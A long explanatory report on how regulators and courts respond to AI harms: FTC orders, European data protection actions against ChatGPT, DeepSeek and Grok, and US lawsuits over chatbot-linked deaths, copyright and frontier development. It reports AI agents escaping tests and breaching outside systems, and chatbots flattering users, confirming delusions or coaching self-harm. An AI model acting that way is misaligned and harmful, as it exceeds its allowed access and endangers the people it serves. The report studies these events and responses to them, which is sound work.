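A first breach of section 5 usually costs a company little, because the FTC generally cannot fine it unless it has also broken an existing order or a specific rule. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ruled that the FTC could not use its main route to court to win refunds for consumers. The FTC's orders must also be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it required "reasonable" data security without saying what that meant. An order to make AI agents "safe" would probably fail for the same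 reason, so the FTC would have to decide which controls to require.

A useful example of a completed AI case is the FTC's action against Everalbum, a California company that ran the photo storage app Ever. In 2018 the company told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. The FTC alleged that the feature was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off until April 2019. The company had also used their photos to develop facial recognition technology for business customers, as NBC News reported in May 2019. The FTC announced a settlement in January 2021 and made it final that May, two years after the report. Everalbum paid no fine but had to delete the models and algorithms it had built with its users' photos.

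At that pace, a case over the breaches of summer 2026 would end in summer 2028, after several more generations of models. It might well take longer, since Everalbum was a small company that settled, while OpenAI and Anthropic can afford years of litigation. An order to delete a frontier model would be far more severe than anything in the Accord. But the FTC would have much less reason to demand deletion than it did with Everalbum, which had deceived users about the photos it trained on. An agent's escape from a test does not make its training data unlawful.

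FTC orders can also be short-lived. In December 2024 the commission finalised an order that barred Rytr, an AI writing company, from selling a tool that generated customer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, had dissented. A year later, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC cancelled the order, citing Trump's plan to remove burdens on AI.

### Changes and penalties so far

Anthropic told the SI Force that its models' unauthorised activity had stopped, and published a report that confirmed several incidents without naming the systems affected. Clayton said officials had told the company to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. The other changes these federal measures have produced are mostly commitments, the first of which are due at the end of December.

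No federal agency appears to have announced a fine, criminal charge or court order over the breaches by early December 2026. Clayton insists that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website, but federal hacking law mostly punishes intentional access, and prosecutors would struggle to prove intent against a company whose agent broke out of a test. The Justice Department set up its own AI task force in November. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* describes its job as stopping foreign actors and fraudsters from compromising or misusing American AI.

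## European data protection authorities and chatbots

European data protection authorities can order a company to stop using personal data before a court has ruled against it. Since 2023 they have used such orders, or the prospect of them, to restrict three chatbots in Italy and interrupt AI training on Europeans' social media posts. Fines have taken much longer, and a court has annulled the largest one against a chatbot developer.

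### How the GDPR applies to language models

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since May 2018. It covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU, and it protects any information about an identifiable person, even if that information is already public. Developers train language models on huge collections of web text that mention millions of people, so training usually involves personal data.

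A developer needs a lawful basis for using personal data from the web. It cannot realistically ask everyone named there for consent, and most of them have no contract with it, so developers usually rely on their "legitimate interests". To do so, a developer must have a lawful interest, such as building a chatbot, and must need the data to pursue it. People's rights must not outweigh that interest, and anyone whose data is used on this basis can object.

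The developer must also tell people what it does with their data, including people who have never used its product. The data must be accurate, and people can ask for corrections. This is difficult with a language model because it generates probable text instead of looking facts up in a record that an engineer could edit. The requirement to check users' ages follows less directly, from the duty to build data protection into a service and from the GDPR's special protection for children.

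National authorities enforce the regulation. They can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue, order it to comply, or stop it from using certain data, temporarily or for good. The authority in the country where a company has its main EU office leads on cross-border cases, an arrangement called the one-stop-shop. Ireland leads for Apple, Google, Meta, X and OpenAI, according to The Insider's *Ирландский регулятор заставил компанию Илона Маска перестать обучать ИИ на данных*. Under Article 66, other authorities can still take urgent measures on their own territory for up to three months.

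### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the bug from the press, and on 30 March its president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from using the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT there without such data, so it blocked users in Italy almost at once.

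The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) lists the regulator's concerns besides the bug: OpenAI seemed to have no lawful basis for training on personal data and had not properly told people about it, ChatGPT made false statements about individuals, and nothing kept children under 13 from using it.

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it used personal data for training and give users and non-users a way to object. It had to correct false information about people, or delete their data if correction was technically impossible. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the basis for training on their conversations, and had to rely on consent or legitimate interests. It also had to introduce age checks and run a public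 information campaign.

OpenAI told the Garante on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and restored ChatGPT in Italy the same day, four weeks after withdrawing it. It had published a privacy notice on training, created an objection form for European users and let users opt out of training on their conversations. But OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct false statements, and the new age check asked for a date of birth, which a child could falsify. In September OpenAI said an outside firm, Yoti, would check identity documents or estimate users' ages from selfies, with an average error of 1.79 years.

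OpenAI could meet these conditions quickly because none of them required it to retrain or delete a model, including GPT-4, which had come out about two weeks before the order. The opt-outs may have slightly reduced the data available for later models, but the Garante set no limits on what those models could do.

### The fine and the Court of Rome

The Garante continued its investigation and formally charged OpenAI in January 2024. In December, twenty-one months after the bug, it announced a €15 million fine. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, the Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. It also faulted OpenAI for failing to notify it of the March 2023 breach and for lacking age checks.

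The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on Italian television, radio, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI had already placed an interview and advertisements in newspapers in May 2023, but it had not agreed their content with the Garante, which doubted that they would reach enough people. OpenAI called the Garante's fine excessive and far above its Italian revenue at the time, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026).

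The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the Garante's decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the regulation. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish authority recognised it as the company's EU establishment in February 2024. In Tribunale di Roma (2026), Judge Damiana Colla held that because the Garante had not reached a final decision by then, it should have transferred the case to Ireland.

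The Garante had sent Ireland the file on violations it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished. Colla rejected this division. She relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. It said that a pending case moves when a company acquires a main EU office. The board had written that the issue arose "mainly" with continuing violations, which Colla read as leaving room for completed ones. She also thought that an authority's power to hear a case should not depend on whether a violation had ended, because that question belongs to the merits.

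ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) predicts that the Irish authority will take up the allegations, but *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis of the ruling, argues that it may have no power to do so. The Irish authority's jurisdiction over OpenAI comes from the company's Irish office, which did not exist when ChatGPT launched. If this argument is right, no authority can now punish the conduct. The regulation does not clearly settle the point, so the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to. It is also unclear whether the Garante has appealed.

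The ruling makes fines easier to avoid but leaves national authorities' emergency power largely intact. Ireland's data protection authority was not yet OpenAI's lead regulator when Italy's Garante issued its 2023 order, and Colla acknowledged that Article 66 of the GDPR still lets national authorities act urgently. The order that changed ChatGPT took ten days, while the fine took twenty-one months and failed in court.

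### Replika, DeepSeek and Character.AI

Italy had used the same emergency power before, against Replika, a companion chatbot from the American company Luka. On 2 February 2023, when Replika had been available for more than five years, the Garante barred Luka from using Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. It suspended the order that June in return for better privacy information and age checks. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million and found that the age checks were still inadequate, so the order had changed the product only partly.

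The Garante moved much faster against DeepSeek. The Chinese company released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and the Garante asked about its use of personal data on 28 January. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and on 30 January the Garante barred it from using Italians' data. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described the ban as still in force in March 2026 and DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market.

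DeepSeek does not appear to have changed its product in response. The ban also restricts its chatbot service more than its models. DeepSeek publishes the models' weights, so an Italian company can run a downloaded copy without sending data to China.

About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek in parallel. It has no EU office, so no single authority leads. *Establish, Then Escape?* points out that, on the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could avoid every pending fine by opening an office and having it recognised just before the first decision. OpenAI had at least established itself in Ireland before the Garante brought charges, but the court's rule would also help a company that opened an EU office purely to escape punishment.

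In July 2026 the Garante fined the developer of Character.AI, another companion chatbot, €158,000 over its handling of data and minors, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. The fine was about one hundredth the size of the annulled ChatGPT fine.

### Ireland's dealings with X and Meta

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) usually negotiates with companies before it tries to compel them. It did so with X, Elon Musk's social network, over training data for the chatbot Grok. X began using Europeans' posts on 7 May 2024 but did not let users opt out until 16 July, according to Verdict's *X accused of processing EU user data without consent*. The DPC went to the Irish High Court on 6 August. Two days later X agreed not to use the data it had collected since May while the case continued.

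No lead authority had taken such action before, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data*. The DPC ended the case in September, when X made its commitment permanent. Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts* described this as a general promise about European users' public posts. But the undertaking X gave in August covered data from May to August 2024, which may explain why the DPC had to return to the subject.

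In April 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully trained Grok on public posts. Engadget's *Ireland's privacy regulator is investigating X's use of public data* noted that the DPC did not explain why it now suspected a violation. The DPC opened another inquiry in February 2026, after users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. X had announced restrictions, but Grok still produced such images on request, according to Mediafax's *Irlanda deschide o anchetă privind imaginile sexualizate generate de chatbotul Grok*. Neither inquiry appears to have produced a decision by early December 2026.

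The DPC's latest intervention concerned Grok Bot, an AI agent. In late October 2026, X began training models on information the agent had gathered about third parties. UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data* gives the example of holiday photos that someone shares with a friend who uses the agent. The person in the photos may never have used Grok Bot or had a chance to object. The DPC asked X to stop, and X had confirmed by 17 November that it had done so, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).

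This took about three weeks and did not require a formal order. Dale Sunderland, one of the DPC's three commissioners, said he objected only to unlawful training on what AI agents collect, not to the agents themselves. The DPC was also talking to another technology company, which he did not name because it had not yet started such training.

Meta planned to train its models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts in the EU from 26 June 2024, but on 14 June it agreed to the DPC's request to wait. It resumed the plan in May 2025 with clearer notices, better objection forms, steps to remove identifying details from the data, and filters on the model's output. The Cross-Border Data Forum says the new conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's original proposal. That may overstate the change, since Meta still relied on legitimate interests and used people's posts unless they objected.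 A German consumer group argued that the new version was still unlawful, but a court in Cologne refused to stop it.

Meta's pause affected a frontier developer's training more directly than any of the other cases, because it kept a large body of text out of the company's models for almost a year. But Meta kept training on other data and released several new Llama models during the pause.

### Whether a model contains personal data

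In September 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the European Data Protection Board how the GDPR applies to AI models, partly to help it deal with complaints about several companies. The board replied that December in Opinion 28/2024. One of the main questions was whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in July 2024 that a language model stores none, because no individual weight holds information such as a person's address. But models can memorise parts of their training text. In 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to print real people's contact details by asking it to repeat a single word forever.

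The European Data Protection Board declined to treat all models as anonymous. A model qualifies only if the likelihood of someone extracting training data about individuals from it and the likelihood of a user obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Authorities must assess this case by case, considering every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A developer can support its case by documenting, for instance, how it filtered the training data and how well the model withstood attempts to extract that data.

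The answer determines how long the GDPR applies. If a model contains personal data, the company that runs it is using personal data even after training has ended. Suppose that a developer trained a model unlawfully:

- If the same developer runs the model, an authority has to consider whether the original violation also makes running it unlawful.
- If another company runs it, that company should have checked how the developer obtained the data.
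- If the developer made the model anonymous before putting it into use, the regulation no longer covers the running of the model, but the developer can still face a penalty for the training.

#### Orders to delete a model

The European Data Protection Board's opinion confirmed that authorities may order a company to erase unlawfully used data and, where narrower measures are not enough, the whole dataset or the model. An earlier article by the law firm RPC, *X suspends personal data training of AI chatbot Grok* (October 2024), therefore seems too confident in saying that a company in X's position might have to delete its training data but had no obligation to delete the resulting model.

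No European authority appears to have ordered the deletion of a large language model. Any such order must be proportionate, and a court could ask why a fine, output filters or partial retraining would not have been enough. The unlawful data may also be a tiny part of the training data for a model that millions of people use legitimately. The FTC could justify deletion against Everalbum much more easily than a European authority could against a frontier developer whose web data included some personal information. Deletion would be more plausible for a specialised model trained mostly on unlawfully obtained data, such as stolen medical records.

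### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to make AI training easier to justify. The amendments, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, would state that developing and running AI can be a legitimate interest, although companies would still have to weigh it against people's rights and let anyone object unconditionally. Developers could also keep small remnants of sensitive data, such as health information, if they had tried to remove it and removing the rest would take disproportionate effort.

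The outcome was still undecided when ADVANT Nctm wrote about the Rome ruling in June 2026, and the GDPR amendments do not appear to have become law by early December. If the amendments pass, authorities will find it harder to argue that training on web data has no lawful basis. They could still act on transparency, the protection of children and the right to object, where they have won most of their changes so far.

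### Criticism of the authorities

Critics complain that enforcement has been sparse and uneven. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, and the European Data Protection Board set up a task force to coordinate them. "One Fine, Zero Survivors", published by the Cross-Border Data Forum, reports that none of these authorities had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026. The count in its title is accurate for the leading developers but leaves out Replika and other companion chatbots.

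PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* blames the one-stop-shop for concentrating power in one country and giving companies a reason to establish themselves there. The problem extends beyond AI and Ireland. Days before the Rome ruling, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon. It largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR but found that the regulator had not properly assessed the company's fault.

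The authorities can reply that fines are a poor measure of their work. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) presents its supervision of AI since 2021 as continuing engagement with companies, backed by monitoring and recommendations. The Cross-Border Data Forum accepts much of this argument. It credits the Italian order with changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. It also thinks that pressure from regulators helped persuade OpenAI to set up the European establishment that the company then used to defeat the Italian fine.

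Negotiation seldom produces a ruling that other companies must follow, and it may not even settle matters with the same company. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, for example, intervened over Grok four times between August 2024 and November 2026.

Others object that the authorities delay useful products. Meta held back its AI assistant in Europe, and Google postponed changes to Gemini after talks with the DPC. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* claims that the GDPR and the EU AI Act, a separate law on AI products, will together make Europe miss the benefits of AI. Its main example is an American entrepreneur who would not bring a tutoring tool to Europe because of the AI Act, not the GDPR. The evidence on the GDPR itself is mostly of delays of weeks to about a year, which harm users, but much less than missing the benefits of AI would.

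Data protection authorities have done little about the most serious risks from AI. None of these cases concerned whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. A developer could satisfy the GDPR by documenting its legitimate interests, removing personal details and honouring objections, and still train a model that was very good at cyberattacks. The authorities could fairly answer that lawmakers told them to protect personal data, not to judge how dangerous a model is.

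## Private lawsuits against AI developers

Anyone injured by an AI product can sue its developer without a regulator's help, whereas European data protection authorities can act only over personal data. In the United States, families have sued over deaths they blame on chatbots, authors over pirated books, and campaign groups over the risk of catastrophe. The suits have cost developers a lot of money and probably hastened some protections for children, but no court appears to have stopped a company from training a frontier model.

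### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most injury suits combine several claims. To prove negligence, the plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused harm. Internal documents can be important evidence. Fortune (2025) reports that seven suits filed in November 2025 accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users.

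A claim of defective design concerns the product more than the company's conduct. In many states the plaintiff must show that a safer design was feasible. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. These rules normally apply only to products, so the plaintiff also has to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product.

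In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must show that the developer knew or should have known of a danger, that it did not warn users adequately, and that an adequate warning could have prevented the harm. *ChatGPT Gave Student Fatal Drug Advice, Parents Say* (Field, 2026) describes a typical allegation. A student's parents say that ChatGPT coached him to mix kratom, a herbal drug, with Xanax and never told him that the mixture would probably kill him.

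A wrongful death claim lets close relatives recover for their own loss. They still have to prove that negligence, a defect or some other wrong caused the death.

Copyright owners have an easier task. They must show that they own the work and that the developer copied it without permission, but they need not prove a financial loss if they registered the work in time. Federal law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 per work and reserves the highest awards for wilful copying. Developers usually plead fair use, a defence that depends mainly on what they did with the work and how the copying affects its market.

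### Free speech, section 230 and causation

Developers argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as speech. American courts have dismissed suits that blamed songs, films and video games for suicides and shootings, partly on First Amendment grounds. Plaintiffs reply that they object to design choices, such as the absence of age checks, and not to the ideas in a conversation.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides, so people generally can't sue Facebook over another user's post. A chatbot developer has a weaker claim to this immunity because its own model writes the answer, although the developer can point out that the user's prompts shape that answer. No appeals court appears to have settled whether Section 230 covers chatbot answers.

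Causation is probably the hardest part of a death case. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that relieved others of liability, though many now make exceptions where it was foreseeable. Defendants can also point to other causes. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His estate's own complaint against OpenAI mentions a divorce and alcohol abuse. His mother's estate sued separately, and Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let both suits continue in April 2026, reasoning that the cause of her death and the cause of his suicide were different questions.

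Some families try to rule out other causes from the start. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, say police found no history of mental illness or family conflict. They also say investigators named his long philosophical conversations with an AI as a contributing factor, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Twenty-three days before he died, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and his parents allege that OpenAI alerted nobody.

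### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after about ten months on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Orlando. She alleged that the company had made its characters seem human without adequately protecting children, and that her son had become dependent on a chatbot based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. The chatbot had sexual conversations with him and, moments before his death, urged him to "come home". Garcia included Google because it had allegedly helped develop the technology and had later hired the founders.

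In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech, because Character Technologies had not explained why text assembled by a language model should count. She let the company raise its users' right to receive speech. She also held that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. The company had not relied on section 230 in its motion, so she did not decide whether it applied.

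Garcia and families in several other states agreed to settle with the defendants in January 2026, about ten months before her scheduled trial. They did not disclose the terms. As a result, no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

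Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. They allege that the chatbot gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to draft a suicide note. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, yet the company never ended the conversations or contacted anyone. In October they also alleged that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its instructions on suicide before Adam's death to keep users talking. If they prove it, they could seek punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

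OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that Adam had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms by getting around the chatbot's safeguards. It also invoked section 230. The Raines can answer that the safeguards are meant to protect users like Adam, a 16-year-old in distress.

Besides money, the Raines want a court order requiring age verification, parental controls and regular audits by an independent monitor. As of early December 2026, their case appears to have had neither a verdict nor a settlement. Many similar suits are in the same court, including three that Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced in October. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported on 1 December that the families did not yet know whether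 the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

### Whether the lawsuits changed the products

Both companies added protections for minors soon after families sued. But officials and journalists were pressing them at almost the same time.

| Lawsuit | Other pressure | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia sues Character Technologies, 22 October 2024 | National press coverage starts the next day | 22 October: suicide-prevention messages and stricter settings for minors |
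| Two Texas families sue Character Technologies, 9 December 2024 | Texas opens an investigation, 12 December | 12 December: separate model for teenagers |
| The Raines sue OpenAI, 26 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies, 25 August | 26 August: promise of parental controls, which start on 29 September |
| More families sue Character Technologies, September 2025 | FTC demands information from chatbot companies, 11 September | 29 October: plan to bar under-18s from open-ended chats |
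| Seven suits against OpenAI, November 2025 | 42 attorneys general demand safeguards, December | January 2026: software that estimates users' ages |

The suits very likely determined the timing of the first and third changes. Character Technologies and OpenAI could have acted earlier, and both made announcements on the day the families sued. The timing of the age-estimation software is harder to attribute to the seven suits, because OpenAI had promised it in September 2025, before they were filed. The attorneys general set their own deadline of 16 January 2026 for companies to commit to changes, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

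Character Technologies attributed its decision to bar minors from open-ended chats to news reports and questions from regulators, and did not mention the lawsuits. This explanation is plausible, though a defendant has good reason not to credit the people suing it. Meta also restricted what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers in August 2025, after a Reuters investigation and complaints from senators, without a comparable suit from a bereaved family. Press and political pressure was evidently enough in that case. In the other cases, the lawsuits were a large part of what journalists reported, so their effect is hard to separate from that of press and political pressure.

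Most of these changes affected the service around the model. In October 2025, however, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, with advice from more than 170 clinicians. This changed how the company trained a leading model, though only in a narrow area. No court had ordered any of the changes, so the companies remained free to reverse them.

### Copyright and the $1.5 billion settlement

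Three authors, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in August 2024 for training its models on their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use because it turned the books into something very different. He also ruled that Anthropic was entitled to buy printed books and scan them. But he held that fair use did not cover the more than seven million pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library.

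He then let the case continue as a class action, which greatly increased the potential damages. The eventual settlement covered about 480,000 books, for which damages could have ranged from about $360 million to about $72 billion. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, and to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to delete or retrain any model.

The sum is large for a copyright case, but it is less than 2% of what Anthropic raised when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. The case gave developers a strong reason to obtain books lawfully, but no reason to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because copyright law does not cover that.

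Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports further suits, brought by two publishers and a group of authors against the companies behind Grok over allegedly pirated books. Claims without evidence of piracy or copied output can be harder to win. Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024) reports that news publishers lost a case over the removal of copyright details from articles used to train ChatGPT, because they had not shown actual harm or a substantial risk that ChatGPT would reproduce their work.

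### Suits aimed at frontier development

Elon Musk's case against OpenAI was the best-known attempt to use private litigation to change how a frontier developer operates. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $40 million. He sued in 2024, arguing that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken its founding agreement by putting profit ahead of the public good. In March 2025 the court refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company while the case continued (NBC Los Angeles, *OpenAI says Musk has run ‘unlawful campaign of harassment' against company*).

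Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless thought that Musk had enough evidence for a jury. She cited a 2017 diary entry in which Brockman considered switching to a for-profit structure, according to The Independent's *Judge indicates Elon Musk's fraud lawsuit against OpenAI will head to trial*. In May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Metz and Rocha report in *OpenAI celebrates court win against Musk, but more challenges lie ahead* that the jury never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal. Even a victory would mainly have changed who controlled OpenAI and profited from it. Musk was also an awkward advocate for slower development because he ran a competing AI company.

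The organisations whose systems AI agents breached in 2026 seem to have a simpler claim, though none appears to have sued a developer by early December. Hugging Face, for instance, could argue that OpenAI negligently failed to contain its test agents. It would not have to prove that OpenAI intended the attack, which federal hacking law would probably require. A recent California statute also bars developers from arguing in their defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Damages might be modest, though, because negligence law often gives no compensation for purely financial losses.

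#### The request to freeze development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits used the breaches in a much broader case. Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that the nonprofits want to immediately ban each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

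The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets courts stop business practices that break other laws. One of their theories is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety. Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general, filed the complaint. He argues in Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* that the companies know their systems are unsafe and that a court should act before a tragedy.

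Much of the evidence comes from the defendants. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the complaint cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI development goes disastrously. Few companies have described their own products this way, and a judge may find it hard to dismiss the danger as campaigners' speculation. But Amodei's estimate concerns the future of AI development as a whole, so it is not an admission that Anthropic's next model will probably cause a disaster.

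Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* describes an earlier request of this kind, a 2023 class action in which anonymous users asked a federal court to freeze ChatGPT's commercial development until OpenAI met a list of conditions. The suit did not produce a freeze. Florida and a group of eight states have also asked courts to restrict OpenAI's development of new models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* links their suits to the nonprofits' case.

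### Standing and harm that has not happened yet

A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing. The plaintiff must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. A danger that everybody shares usually does not qualify. *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) identifies the standing requirement as a significant barrier in AI cases, where harm may be diffuse or indirect, and points out that agencies can act on potential risks without meeting it.

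Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii resident, encountered this barrier in 2025. Hunt had spent two years trying to persuade state legislators to create an Office of AI Safety, according to Hunt's essay in Today Headline, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. When the bills failed, Hunt asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company could demonstrate comprehensive safety measures. OpenAI argued that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

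Hunt claimed a personal stake in the case, citing expertise in AI safety. The court found that Hunt lacked standing but allowed an amended complaint on most of the claims, according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*. Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reports that by October 2025 Hunt had filed the amended complaint and again asked for an order against OpenAI. The case does not appear to have led to a ban on ChatGPT in Hawaii.

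The four nonprofits may do better in a California court, which does not have to apply the federal test. The state's unfair competition law instead requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the nonprofits claim to have diverted resources from other planned work to deal with threatened harms from AI. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. The following year the US Supreme Court took a narrower view of such claims in federal cases.

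Standing would only get the nonprofits into court. They could argue for a preliminary injunction on the grounds that nobody could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe afterwards. But judges normally want evidence that the harm is likely and imminent, and experts disagree widely about both. An injunction would also impose huge costs on the companies and their customers if the danger turned out to be small.

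A judge would also have to decide what "more capable" means. A new model might be better at mathematics but worse at hacking, or equally capable and much cheaper to run. Somebody would have to test each model and settle disputes about the results, which is roughly a regulator's job. California judges can decline to issue orders under the unfair competition law if those orders would draw them into complex economic policy, and the companies will surely ask them to decline. A judge who agrees could tell the nonprofits to go back to the legislature.

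Courts are much more willing to act against a specific threat. In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe said that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would do so again. *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) asked the court to bar him from OpenAI's products and make the company check for new accounts. At an emergency hearing, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order required little change. Plaintiffs in a case about agent breaches might similarly have more success asking for better isolation during tests than for a halt to all development.

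### The case for and against relying on liability

Liability law can work without lawmakers predicting what will go wrong. A legislature in 2020 would almost certainly not have written rules for chatbots that encourage delusions, but families could bring negligence claims as soon as the harm appeared. Developers know more about their models than officials do, and the prospect of damages gives them a reason to use that knowledge. Lawsuits can also force developers to disclose internal documents. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that liability may be the best tool for shaping developers' decisions.

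However, ordinary damages cover only the harm that occurred. Suppose an escaped agent causes $1 million of damage, but the same carelessness had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion. The average harm from taking that risk is about $100 million, a hundred times what the victim could recover. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil proposes changing tort law so that people can sue over such near-catastrophes. The aim is to make a company pay for the risk beforehand, because it could not pay after a real catastrophe.

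Judges could make part of this change without a statute. But a jury would have to estimate the one-in-1,000 figure, and in AI cases nobody knows how to do that reliably. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, far below the hundredfold increase in this example.

Others value lawsuits as a way to slow the industry down. *Legal assistance for victims of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed a charity that would help victims sue and so make AI a less attractive investment. The Bartz settlement is evidence against this effect, because investors continued to invest heavily in Anthropic after it agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Many large awards might still deter investment, especially in smaller companies.

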